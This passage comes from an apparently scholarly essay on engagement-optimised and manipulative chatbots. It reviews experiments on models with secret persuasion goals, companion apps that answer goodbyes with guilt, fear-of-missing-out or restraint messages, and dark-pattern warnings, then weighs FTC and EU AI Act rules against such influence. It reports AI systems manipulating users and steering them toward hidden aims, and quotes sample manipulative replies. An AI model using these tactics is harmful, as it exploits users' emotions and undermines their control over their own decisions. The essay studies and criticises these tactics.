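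The researchers measured success by whether people changed their views and whether they then acted on their new views, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The table shows how many of the people who started on the other side switched, calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a secret goal | Model with a secret goal and manipulative instructions |
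|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Instructing the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its policy replies that contained manipulative tactics. But the extra success on policy was small enough to be due to chance, as it was on investments. The instructions clearly changed more minds only on health. In the policy conversations, appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less success, and maligning other people with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt on people who were already resisting it.

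Akbulut and colleagues didn't test companionship, which they mention as a subject for further work, so their results don't show that guilt trips fail on companion apps. Guilt is a poor reason to change one's mind about farm subsidies, but a guilt trip about leaving an app only has to make leaving unpleasant.

The measure of success also doesn't distinguish participants who switched because of a good argument, and so lost nothing, from those whom the model frightened into switching, so the study shows that the model persuaded people but not that they decided badly. Its count of attempts is better evidence about whether a system tries to manipulate people, although the tactics are hard to identify. On a set of difficult examples, the judging model's accuracy against human raters was only 57 per cent. Tappin's question applies here too, because a conversation with a balanced chatbot would have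 been a more informative comparison than cards.

A much smaller study, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), examined how users experience steering. For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day, without at first being told that it had a goal for each conversation. The participants set limits and Day kept steering, so control passed back and forth. Some felt "pushed" when it persisted with a subject. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt empowered and others were disenchanted. Interviews with 22 people can't show how common either reaction is, but they suggest that being steered bothers some people even when they can't point to any harm.

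### Dependence on chatbots

Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke, and what they talked about. By the end, those who had used ChatGPT most were lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

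This is the study's most alarming result, but it is correlational, because the researchers didn't decide how long each person used ChatGPT. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were lonely that month may have used it more. On average, both loneliness and time with other people fell slightly. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may have had nothing to do with either change.

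The experimental part of the study is less worrying. One of the voices was designed to be more expressive and emotionally engaging, and people used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. At the same level of use, they were less dependent than people who typed, although the advantage faded among heavy users. But because this comparison holds time constant, it would miss any increase in dependence caused by an engaging voice getting people to talk for longer.

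Another trial found no sign that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either used a companion chatbot or played word games each day. Four weeks after the study ended, 62 per cent of the word-game group said they had carried on for at least a while, compared with 22 per cent of the chatbot group. This counts against the idea that most people find such products irresistible. But only 65 people in each group answered the question, so the trial could easily have missed a small minority who become strongly attached. The researchers also assigned participants to the chatbot, whereas people who download a companion app have usually gone looking for one.

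Some chatbots seem to improve users' mental health. Tappin describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. Over four weeks, it reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Waiting for treatment may make people feel worse, so the comparison probably overstates Therabot's benefit. The trial is also weak evidence about the effects of products that companies tune for engagement.

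Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that current scales didn't match young adults' own reports of whether they were dependent on AI. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes several kinds of addiction, but acknowledges that critics see too little evidence of damage to people's lives to call it addiction. People can also be dependent without losing rational agency. Someone may be upset at the thought of losing a chatbot, as they would be at losing a friend, and still run their life well.

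### Lasting decline

Hardly any of this research tests whether engagement-optimised systems leave people with less self-control or worse judgement in the rest of their lives. Cheng and colleagues studied the effects of a single reply or conversation. Allcott and colleagues found a habit of using the same few apps that lasted for weeks.

The closest evidence is a side result of that experiment. People paid to use social media less reported that they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Their overall well-being improved by only 0.09 standard deviations, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. People need concentration for almost everything they do, so this result deserves following up. But it relies on self-reports collected while participants were still being paid. They may have concentrated better because they were picking up their phones less, in which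 case the apps had been interrupting their attention without damaging it.

Longer studies of chatbots have begun. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up participants in a five-week experiment from 2024 to find out what predicted problematic use a year later. Its survey asked about dependence, loneliness and the harm that people thought AI had done them. Researchers could use the answers to identify people who are struggling with a chatbot, but not to tell whether those people have also become worse at stopping other activities, such as reading a novel late at night.

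## Whether knowing about the influence protects the user

Someone who has trouble closing an app might find it easier if they knew how the app was influencing them. On the hidden-influence view, this knowledge should end the manipulation. But if manipulation can be open, a user might fully understand the influence and still have trouble leaving. Several experiments now provide evidence relevant to this disagreement, although the researchers were mostly studying other questions.

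### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues, who found the guilt appeals on companion apps, studied goodbyes because a user who says goodbye clearly wants to leave. They started new conversations on six apps and, after four exchanges, typed a message such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people classified the 1,200 replies, 200 from each app.

On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, so companies can build a companion that doesn't manipulate users who want to leave. Chai's position as the lowest of the five is a little surprising, because its published training method rewarded replies that kept people writing. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, or that kind of training may favour other tactics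 over pressuring users who say goodbye.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics in an experiment with 1,161 people. Each participant talked to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative message based on the apps' real replies. Participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten more minutes.

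The table gives the results. The last column is a judgement about whether each tactic depends on the user believing something false.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies on real apps | Average stay afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Needs a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | – |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | No |
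| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | Sometimes |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | No |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | Sometimes |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | No |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – | No |

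The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a reply can use more than one tactic. None of the six tactics always depends on a false belief. The restraint message can get a reaction even from users who know that the software hasn't grabbed their arm. "I need you" may work on some users because they think the companion can suffer, and on others because they find it awkward to leave a character who is begging. The fear-of-missing-out message works only if the user expects to hear something worthwhile, but that expectation may be correct.

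All five of the messages tested kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The message with the largest effect raised the number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as a 14-fold increase, and added 82 seconds. The plea "I need you" added only 26 seconds, far less than the forty minutes in the "goodnight" example, though nobody in the experiment could have stayed that long.

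Much of the extra activity also consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message. In three-quarters of them, the participant lost some time but said again that they were going. The decision to leave was not entirely their own, though, since the experimenters had told them when to say goodbye.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

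After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues estimated how far each feeling accounted for the extra activity. Expected enjoyment accounted for none of it, which counts against the claim that people stay because they like the product. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out message made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. The message worked equally well after five minutes of chatting and after fifteen.

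Guilt didn't account for any of the extra activity either. The researchers had expected this, because guilt usually depends on an established relationship and the participants had only just met Jessie. The result is therefore weak evidence about users who have talked to the same companion for months, and the role of guilt in the "goodnight" example is still an assumption.

Curiosity and anger did play a part, and awareness should affect them in opposite ways. People are curious about "one more thing" because they expect it to be interesting. Once they realise the message is there to keep them talking, they have less reason to expect that. The latest findings, as summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), fit this explanation, since curiosity has less effect on people who perceive an intent to manipulate. This is good evidence that awareness protects people to some extent, at least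 against this tactic.

Anger, by contrast, comes from noticing the tactic. It helped to explain why participants sent more messages and wrote more words after all five tactics, though not why they stayed longer. Some told Jessie off. One person answered the restraint message with "weirdo...", and of the replies to that message that the researchers read, a third were hostile. It is doubtful that Jessie manipulated someone who saw the tactic, said what they thought of it and left.

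Politeness is a better example of influence that works even when people are aware of it. More than half of the people who wrote back after Jessie's plea did so politely, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to talk again later. They knew they were talking to an AI and had already said goodbye. They seem to have followed the usual rule against walking away from someone who is upset, even though they had no reason to think anyone was upset.

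In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and judged it as outside observers. They rated all five manipulative messages as more manipulative than a neutral one. The plea and the restraint message made them much more inclined to stop using the app, but the fear-of-missing-out message didn't. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this last kind of manipulation. The ratings suggest that people can detect it when asked to look for it, but perhaps don't think to look during a conversation.

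This is a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. If a moment's thought is enough to recognise the message as a hook, then its influence isn't hidden in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense, and their view implies that the most effective tactic in the experiment isn't manipulative.

### Warnings during a conversation

De Freitas and colleagues varied what the chatbot wrote but not what people knew about it. An experiment in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether this knowledge protects people.

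In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a presentation about social media. At ten points the chatbot used a dark pattern, such as flattering the user or claiming to remember the smell of bread, and then the user had to make a choice. In one case, it warmly recommended a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious.

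Two groups of participants had help from a cartoon dog beside the chat. When a separate AI system detected a dark pattern, the dog barked, named the suspected kind of pattern and asked a question. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to write an answer before continuing. Two further groups instead read about dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example.

| Group | Choices that followed the chatbot's suggestion | Dark patterns flagged |
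|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss reduced the share choosing the worse option by too much to put down to chance. When people chose a hotel, it cut the share picking the worse one from 50 to 13 per cent. Yet people who got this warning flagged hardly more messages than people without help, and afterwards they didn't report noticing more manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that detecting manipulation and resisting it may be separate.

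They may well be, but these results don't establish it. The dog had already pointed out the suspicious messages, so participants may have seen no point in flagging them again. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience most often, 14 per cent of the time, but still followed 73 per cent of the suggestions that came with them. Since they didn't follow the other 27 per cent, everyone who flagged such a message could have rejected its suggestion.

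It is also unclear how much of the remaining 53.7 per cent was due to manipulation, because the experiment had no group whose chatbot made the same suggestions without dark patterns. People may have accepted some suggestions because they were good ideas, even if they came with flattery. The dog may also have discouraged good choices, since it barked about four times per person at messages that weren't supposed to contain a dark pattern.

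Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite two shopping experiments that make a stronger case for separating detecting influence from resisting it. In one, "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the influence of a chatbot that was promoting products. In the other, people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted option. Someone who thinks manipulation can be open would predict almost exactly this, although some of the people who chose the promoted product may have liked it.

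The companion app's notice about long conversations resembles a briefing, because the user read it long before midnight. A label on the message itself would be more like the dog's warning. The warning did slightly better than the briefings, but with only 30 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Timing could plausibly matter, because people have to remember a notice when they need it.

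### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Many proposed chatbot laws rely on a simpler form of disclosure, regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria, who helped compile the list of chatbot dark patterns, told Karpas that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond. Rose Guingrich told Science Friday that people form friendships and romances with chatbots while saying they know they are talking to a machine.

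Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers behind the cartoon dog, doubts that users are so clear about it, and told KQED that it takes little for people to feel that there is some sort of person behind the screen. People responded this way even to ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed simple rules. Both observations can be true. Someone can give the right answer when asked and still half believe otherwise during a conversation, and a reminder might help that person for a moment.

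These are researchers' impressions rather than tests of reminders. In the closest experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that advice influenced people just as much when they thought it came from an AI. The participants who were polite to Jessie also knew she was not a person. Both results suggest that a reminder would do little by itself.

Even if reminding users that they are talking to an AI proved useless, this would hardly count against the hidden-influence view. Users can't learn from such a reminder who wants to influence them, how, or why, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could fairly say that it leaves the influence as hidden as it was before.

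### Transparency as a means of manipulation

A fuller disclosure could also fail because companies can use disclosures themselves to influence people. *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) develops this idea from Wang's argument about the FICO credit score. More than 90 per cent of US lenders use the score, and information about what goes into it is public. People learn that it rewards paying bills on time, and gradually start treating its requirements as natural standards of responsible behaviour. Wang thinks they then stop asking whether the system is fair, which suits the lenders. On this argument, accurate information about the system manipulates people by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

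Klenk rejects that explanation. Following norms is an ordinary human trait, not a weakness, and if the scoring system is unfair, it was already unfair before anyone published the details. Publishing them doesn't obviously leave borrowers worse off than keeping them secret would.

But Klenk thinks Wang's conclusion can be right for another reason. On the indifference view, whether influence is manipulative depends on why someone chose that means of influence. If an operator publishes information to make a good impression, without caring whether it helps users see what reasons they have, the disclosure is manipulative even if it is true.

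Suppose the company behind the companion app chooses its disclosure the same way it chose "I'll be lonely", by writing twenty accurate notices about its aims, testing them on new users and keeping the one that leads to the longest chats. The chosen notice might be, "We've worked hard to make your companion someone you'll want to keep talking to." This is true and mentions the aim of long conversations, but it reads like a recommendation.

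Klenk also mentions companies that disclose information only to satisfy a regulator. This seems less clearly manipulative, because Klenk's definition requires an aim to influence someone, and a company that only wants to obey the law may not be trying to influence users.

On the version of the view that Klenk adopts here, only the influencer's motives determine whether influence is manipulative. A clear notice published for the sake of the company's image would be manipulative, while a baffling notice from a company that sincerely wanted to inform people would not. So the argument doesn't show that manipulative disclosures fail to protect users, and a regulator would still have to test how a notice affects them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to worry that reassuring notices could do harm, because people who trusted AI more followed more of the chatbot's suggestions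 and reported noticing less manipulation. But the researchers measured trust only after the conversation, so people's trust may have resulted from how the conversation went.

### Open-label placebos

Cohen gives the example of open-label placebos, which are pills that a doctor gives a patient while saying that they contain no active ingredient. If they do make some patients feel better, then this sort of influence can work without being hidden.

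The analogy doesn't extend much further. The patient takes the pill to feel better, whereas the message works against the user's wish to go to sleep. Doctors may also tell patients that placebos can help, and that explanation could contribute to the effect. An equivalent notice in the companion app would have to say, "Messages like this one tend to keep people talking," in the hope that this would weaken the message's effect.

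Pain also differs from the decision to stay in an app, because a patient can't simply decide to have less pain, while a user can decide to close the app. Someone could therefore accept everything about placebos and still think that knowing about an influence restores control over decisions. Patients also know whether they have received a pill, so some may report an improvement because they think the doctor hopes for one. At most, placebos make it less surprising that "I'll be lonely" could make a user feel bad even after they have understood it, but they don't show that the user would stay.

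### Which view the evidence favours

The experiments can test the practical claim that makes the hidden-influence view attractive, that people who know about an influence are back in charge of their decisions. They cannot settle what "manipulation" means, so someone who holds this view can accept all these results and still say that the people who understood the influence and gave in were not manipulated.

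The claim that knowing about the influence protects the user is partly right. Curiosity had less effect on people who perceived an intent to manipulate them, and a timely warning kept most people away from the worse hotel. Those who argue that manipulation can be open shouldn't treat this knowledge as useless.

But the evidence counts against the stronger claim that knowing about the influence is enough to protect the user. People who knew they were talking to software still answered politely when it begged them to stay, and shoppers who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often bought what it promoted. This modestly supports the view that manipulation can be open. The support is only modest because the polite replies took seconds rather than hours, and the shoppers may have been content with their purchases.

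The case that divides the two views most sharply is untested, but researchers could test it by adding a third group to the proposed comparison of "Sleep well" with the guilt trip. This group would get the guilt trip with a label explaining why the app had chosen it, and the researchers would check that people understood the label. If those who understood it left as promptly as those who got "Sleep well", the hidden-influence view would be right that disclosure solves the problem. If they stayed nearly as long as people who got the guilt trip without a label, and regretted it the next day, it would be hard to maintain that the app had merely offered them a choice.

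## Whether laws against deception and manipulation reach open influence

General laws against deceiving and manipulating people already apply to companion apps, so regulators do not need to wait for that experiment. The "goodnight" example is a hard case for these laws because the user believes nothing false.

### Deception under US consumer law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, so a company can break the law without misleading anyone.

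According to an FTC policy statement (1983), the agency must show that a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose.

The FTC's test for deception doesn't depend on what one particular user believed. A company that mentions its aim only in the small print may be deceiving its customers even if a few of them find the passage. If it sells the app mainly to lonely people, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the company's claims. A company that wins customers through a misleading first contact may have broken the law even if it tells them the truth afterwards. An advertisement for "a friend who only wants the best for you" could therefore be deceptive despite an honest notice inside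 the app.

Suppose the makers in the example ran no such advertisement and every user saw the notice. A reasonable user would then know that the makers want long conversations. The app's statement "I'll be lonely" would still be false if the app can't be lonely, but the FTC generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. If a survey found that many reasonable users took the statement literally, the FTC could bring a case on their behalf, but that case would rest on a false belief that the user in the example doesn't have.

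In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply the same test to the aims of AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that companies market AI systems as accurate and useful, so a company may deceive people if it secretly designs its system to pursue some other objective. The FTC (2026) is mainly worried about ideological objectives, and about state laws that it thinks force companies to adopt them. But the same reasoning would seem to apply equally to an assistant sold as a helpful adviser and quietly tuned to prolong conversations.

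The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also says that a company may avoid deceiving people by making "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model". The disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what people expect. The makers of the companion app have already made such a disclosure, so the FTC has no ground for acting against them under this theory, much as a critic who holds the hidden-influence view has no ground for calling them manipulators.

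### Unfairness, and what people can reasonably avoid

Unfairness looks more promising, because it requires no false belief. The FTC set out a three-part test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote it into the statute. As *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes the current law, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if:

1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
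2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The makers would have trouble with the third part if the FTC challenged only the goodbye message. Companionship may be a large benefit, but users would still have it if the app replied "Sleep well" instead.

It is less clear whether the injury is substantial. In its 1980 letter, the FTC was concerned mostly with lost money and risks to health, and wrote that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough. In a footnote, however, it accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Forty minutes of lost sleep is a small harm, but an app with millions of users could cause a great deal of it. In another footnote, the FTC accepted that emotional effects could count in extreme cases, and cited for comparison a law that bans debt collectors from making harassing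 late-night calls.

The second part is the main obstacle. The FTC expects consumers to compare their options and avoid those that don't suit them. In a 1988 case about the pest-control company Orkin, a federal appeals court explained that people can avoid an injury beforehand if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to prevent it. The user at midnight seems to have had both, since the notice gave them a reason to expect such messages and they could close the app. So the notice helps the makers against a charge of unfairness, as well as protecting them from a charge of deception.

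One could reply that the word "reasonably" matters. According to the letter, the FTC acts when a seller "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", and the obstacle doesn't have to be hidden. The letter cites the Arthur Murray dance studios, whose teams of salesmen used emotional pressure and refused to let customers leave the room until they had signed a contract. The customers could see what was happening. Guilt might be an obstacle too, particularly for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

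But a locked room is a much bigger obstacle than a sad message. The FTC admitted in 1980 that "undue influence" in advertising and promotion is hard to define, and said it would act only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. The law of unfairness therefore reaches open influence, but mostly where it comes close to coercion, which is roughly where Bělohrad thought open influence belonged.

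If studies showed that people who understood the guilt trip still stayed much longer than they had planned, and that most of them regretted it, the FTC could argue that ordinary people can't reasonably avoid the injury even though nothing physically stops them from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments don't show nearly that much, because the delays they measured were so short. The argument would be easier to make for children, because nobody expects them to have the same foresight or self-control as adults.

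### Complaints about companion apps

In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) summarises the allegations. Some are conventional, such as fake testimonials and unproven claims about mental health. The groups also object that Replika's design makes users emotionally dependent, but they present this as deception too, arguing that the app's humanlike features deceive people into forming unhealthy attachments.

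An advantage of alleging deception is that the FTC doesn't have to show that users couldn't have avoided the harm. But a theory based on deception doesn't protect people who become attached to a chatbot while knowing exactly what it is.

In a June 2025 complaint, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups alleged that therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio involved unfair and deceptive practices and the unlicensed practice of medicine. A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist makes a false statement about something obviously important, so this complaint fits existing law much better than a complaint about a chatbot's clinginess would.

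In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked, among other things, how they make money from user engagement, and the answers could include internal records that show how a company chose its messages. The orders were not accusations, because the FTC issued them under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. Its main interest was in children. Neither the complaints nor the study seems to have led to a public FTC case about chatbots that pressure people to stay. The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, but these concern a different matter, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

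State attorneys general have gone further with Character.AI, whose parent company is now in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states' investigation found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for safeguards in any sale of the business. A buyer could lift the restrictions that the company had voluntarily placed on minors' use.

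### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by name. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
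3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to be.

The first condition treats manipulation and deception as alternatives, so a system can meet it without deceiving anyone. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, criticised an earlier, narrower draft for concentrating on subliminal techniques, for which there was little evidence. It also recommended adding harm to people's time and autonomy to the list of harms. The legislators widened the range of techniques covered but didn't add those harms.

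Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory explanation, comes closer to recognising open manipulation than any of the FTC's statements. It describes techniques that people are not consciously aware of, and techniques they are aware of but "are not able to control or resist". The user at midnight might well be unable to resist in this way.

A recital can help a court interpret a law but can't override its wording, and Article 5 refers to an "informed decision". The makers could argue that nobody could have been better informed than this user. The Commission could reply that the ability to make an informed decision includes the ability to act on what one knows. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the recital's remark about people who are aware of a technique but can't resist it would have no effect. But finding a technique hard to resist isn't the same as being unable to resist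 it, and someone who regularly says goodnight and closes the app has shown that they can resist.

The guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 say that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or through reinforcement learning on human feedback, and that the ban can apply even if no person intended the manipulation. This makes it difficult for a company to use the word "purposefully" as an excuse when its reward model has learned to favour guilt trips without anyone planning it. On intent, the guidelines are closer to Klenk, or to Pepp and colleagues, than to philosophers who think a manipulator must have a plan.

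Most engagement-optimised systems will escape the ban because of the last condition. The recital refers to serious effects on health or finances, although it allows for harm that accumulates over time. Under the guidelines, a companion system may lawfully have a humanlike design that makes it more appealing and encourages engagement, as long as it doesn't also use manipulative or deceptive practices in ways likely to cause serious harm, such as a seriously unhealthy attachment. One late night falls far short of serious harm, but a year of late nights might qualify if the person has become depressed or lost a job through exhaustion.

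Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't mention informed decisions or any special technique, so a company gains little by showing that a fourteen-year-old had read its notice. The guidelines' examples include games that use unpredictable, personalised rewards to make children play compulsively, and humanlike chatbots that foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they spend chatting.

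This provision probably doesn't protect a lonely adult, since loneliness by itself is not a disability and it isn't obviously a "social situation" of the kind the legislators had in mind, such as extreme poverty. The essay on the OECD's site had proposed treating any measurable psychological difference as a vulnerability if a system exploits it. That would have covered a system that learns which users feel guilty most easily and exploits this.

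### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader rule that applies even without significant harm. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions".

The rule requires that decisions be free as well as informed, so a company can't answer a complaint merely by showing that its users were informed. The rule also covers familiar forms of open pressure. The Commission may issue guidance on practices that include repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. The user who typed "goodnight" had already chosen to leave, and "You're leaving already?" asks them to make that choice again.

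But the rule may not apply to the app. It covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information from their users and make it available to the public. A social network does this, and so may a service where people publish characters for others to talk to. A private conversation with one company's chatbot doesn't fit the definition. The rule also generally exempts small companies. For social media, it is uncertain whether an "interface" includes the ranking of posts as well as the buttons and menus around them.

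Article 25 also does not apply to practices already covered by EU data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. That directive bans aggressive practices as well as misleading ones. An aggressive practice can involve "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a decision that the directive can protect. A lawyer could therefore argue that a companion app has power over a user who depends on it, and that guilt is a form of pressure. The argument is plausible but indirect, which is one reason the Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act.

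### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein thinks the law should go beyond deception and recognise a right not to be manipulated. His book *Manipulation* (2025) opens with a list of cases that a definition of manipulation would have to classify. In one, a video feed uses AI to maximise engagement, and some users, many of them teenagers, come to seem addicted. In another, a father hoping for a visit tells his adult child that raising them "wasn't always a lot of fun" and that he may not live much longer. Neither case has to involve a false belief.

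Sunstein compares liars and deceivers to thieves because they take people's money, time, votes or sympathy without consent. In his work on the proposed right, he extends the comparison to some manipulators and argues that the law should forbid theft by force, lies or manipulation. The comparison suits engagement optimisation fairly well, since the user loses time at midnight, but it is weaker for this particular user because it is disputed whether someone who knowingly stays has lost the time or given it away.

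He distinguishes a moral right not to be manipulated from a legal one. He thinks nearly everyone has a moral complaint against a manipulator, but a general law against manipulation would cover even fathers who manipulate people into visiting them. Lies and cruelty are not usually illegal either. He therefore suggests starting with particular practices that are clearly harmful, and describing them as manipulation so that nobody has to prove fraud. His examples are mostly about money, such as a hotel that advertises a $200 room and then adds $90 in fees. The same principle could support a rule against pressing users to stay after they have said goodbye.

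This is why Sunstein doesn't need a single definition. He doubts that any one could cover everything people call manipulation, so he offers two accounts and says that there are others. Philosophers look for conditions that fit every case, so a single counterexample can defeat a proposed definition. A legislator needs a definition that picks out the practices the law ought to stop. It doesn't matter if that definition gives odd results about seduction or job interviews, as long as the law doesn't apply to them.

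A regulator still has to decide whether the law should stop any open practices, and an approximate definition of manipulation could include or exclude them. If legislators define manipulation as a kind of trickery, the law won't cover the case of the user at midnight. The definition Sunstein used in earlier work, influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice, would probably cover it.

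### The objection that the law would be too vague

In the United States, courts can strike down a law that doesn't give fair warning of what it forbids or that lets officials enforce it however they like. A law that said "Do not manipulate your users" seems to have both faults. After decades of work, philosophers still disagree about whether an open guilt trip counts as manipulation, so a company's lawyers would have trouble telling whether the law forbids it.

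Vague rules about speech also give officials leverage over companies. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the digital-rights group EFF (2026) argue that the vagueness and political origins of the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy would allow "jawboning", in which officials informally press companies to change what their systems produce. A company that fears an investigation may give in even if it would have won in court. A general ban on manipulative AI would tempt officials to apply the same pressure.

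Defenders of a broad rule can point to the history of the word "unfair". When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it chose general language because it thought a complete list of unfair practices would be impossible to write and easy to evade. The Supreme Court accepted in 1931 that the word's meaning would have to emerge from decisions in particular cases. That meaning eventually emerged, and the three-part test is much clearer than the original statute.

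But that took several decades, and AI companies release new models every few months. A better reply is that a law can ban specific tactics. A rule such as "When a user says goodbye, do not answer with an appeal to guilt" is easier to apply than most of consumer law, but it is also easy to get around. A company that removed guilt trips could switch to "I want to say one more thing", which kept people longer in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment anyway. Training can produce such substitutes without anyone looking for them, as it did with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant.

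It therefore makes sense to combine a general standard with a list of examples that regulators can extend. Part of the standard could be Tarsney's test of what people would endorse if they had the relevant facts and time to think. The test is suitable because researchers can at least estimate the answer for a large group of users, which they can't do for a phrase like "respect for autonomy".

### The objection from freedom of speech

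Keith Fentonmiller argues in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate a chatbot's output, because that output consists of words. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games as it protects books, although they are interactive and sold for profit. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media platform's decisions about what to show as a form of editing. Fentonmiller thinks the design of a language model is no different in law. He also recalls that in 2004 the FTC refused to act against Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because the agency would have had to judge the news itself.

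He targets the FTC's theory of deception, but his objection is even more serious for laws against open manipulation. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a regulator who concedes that nobody was misled has a harder task than one who proves deception. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), about the use of prescription records to market drugs to doctors, the Supreme Court wrote that a state can't silence speech for being "too persuasive". A company could fairly argue that a ban on messages that keep people talking silences speech for that reason.

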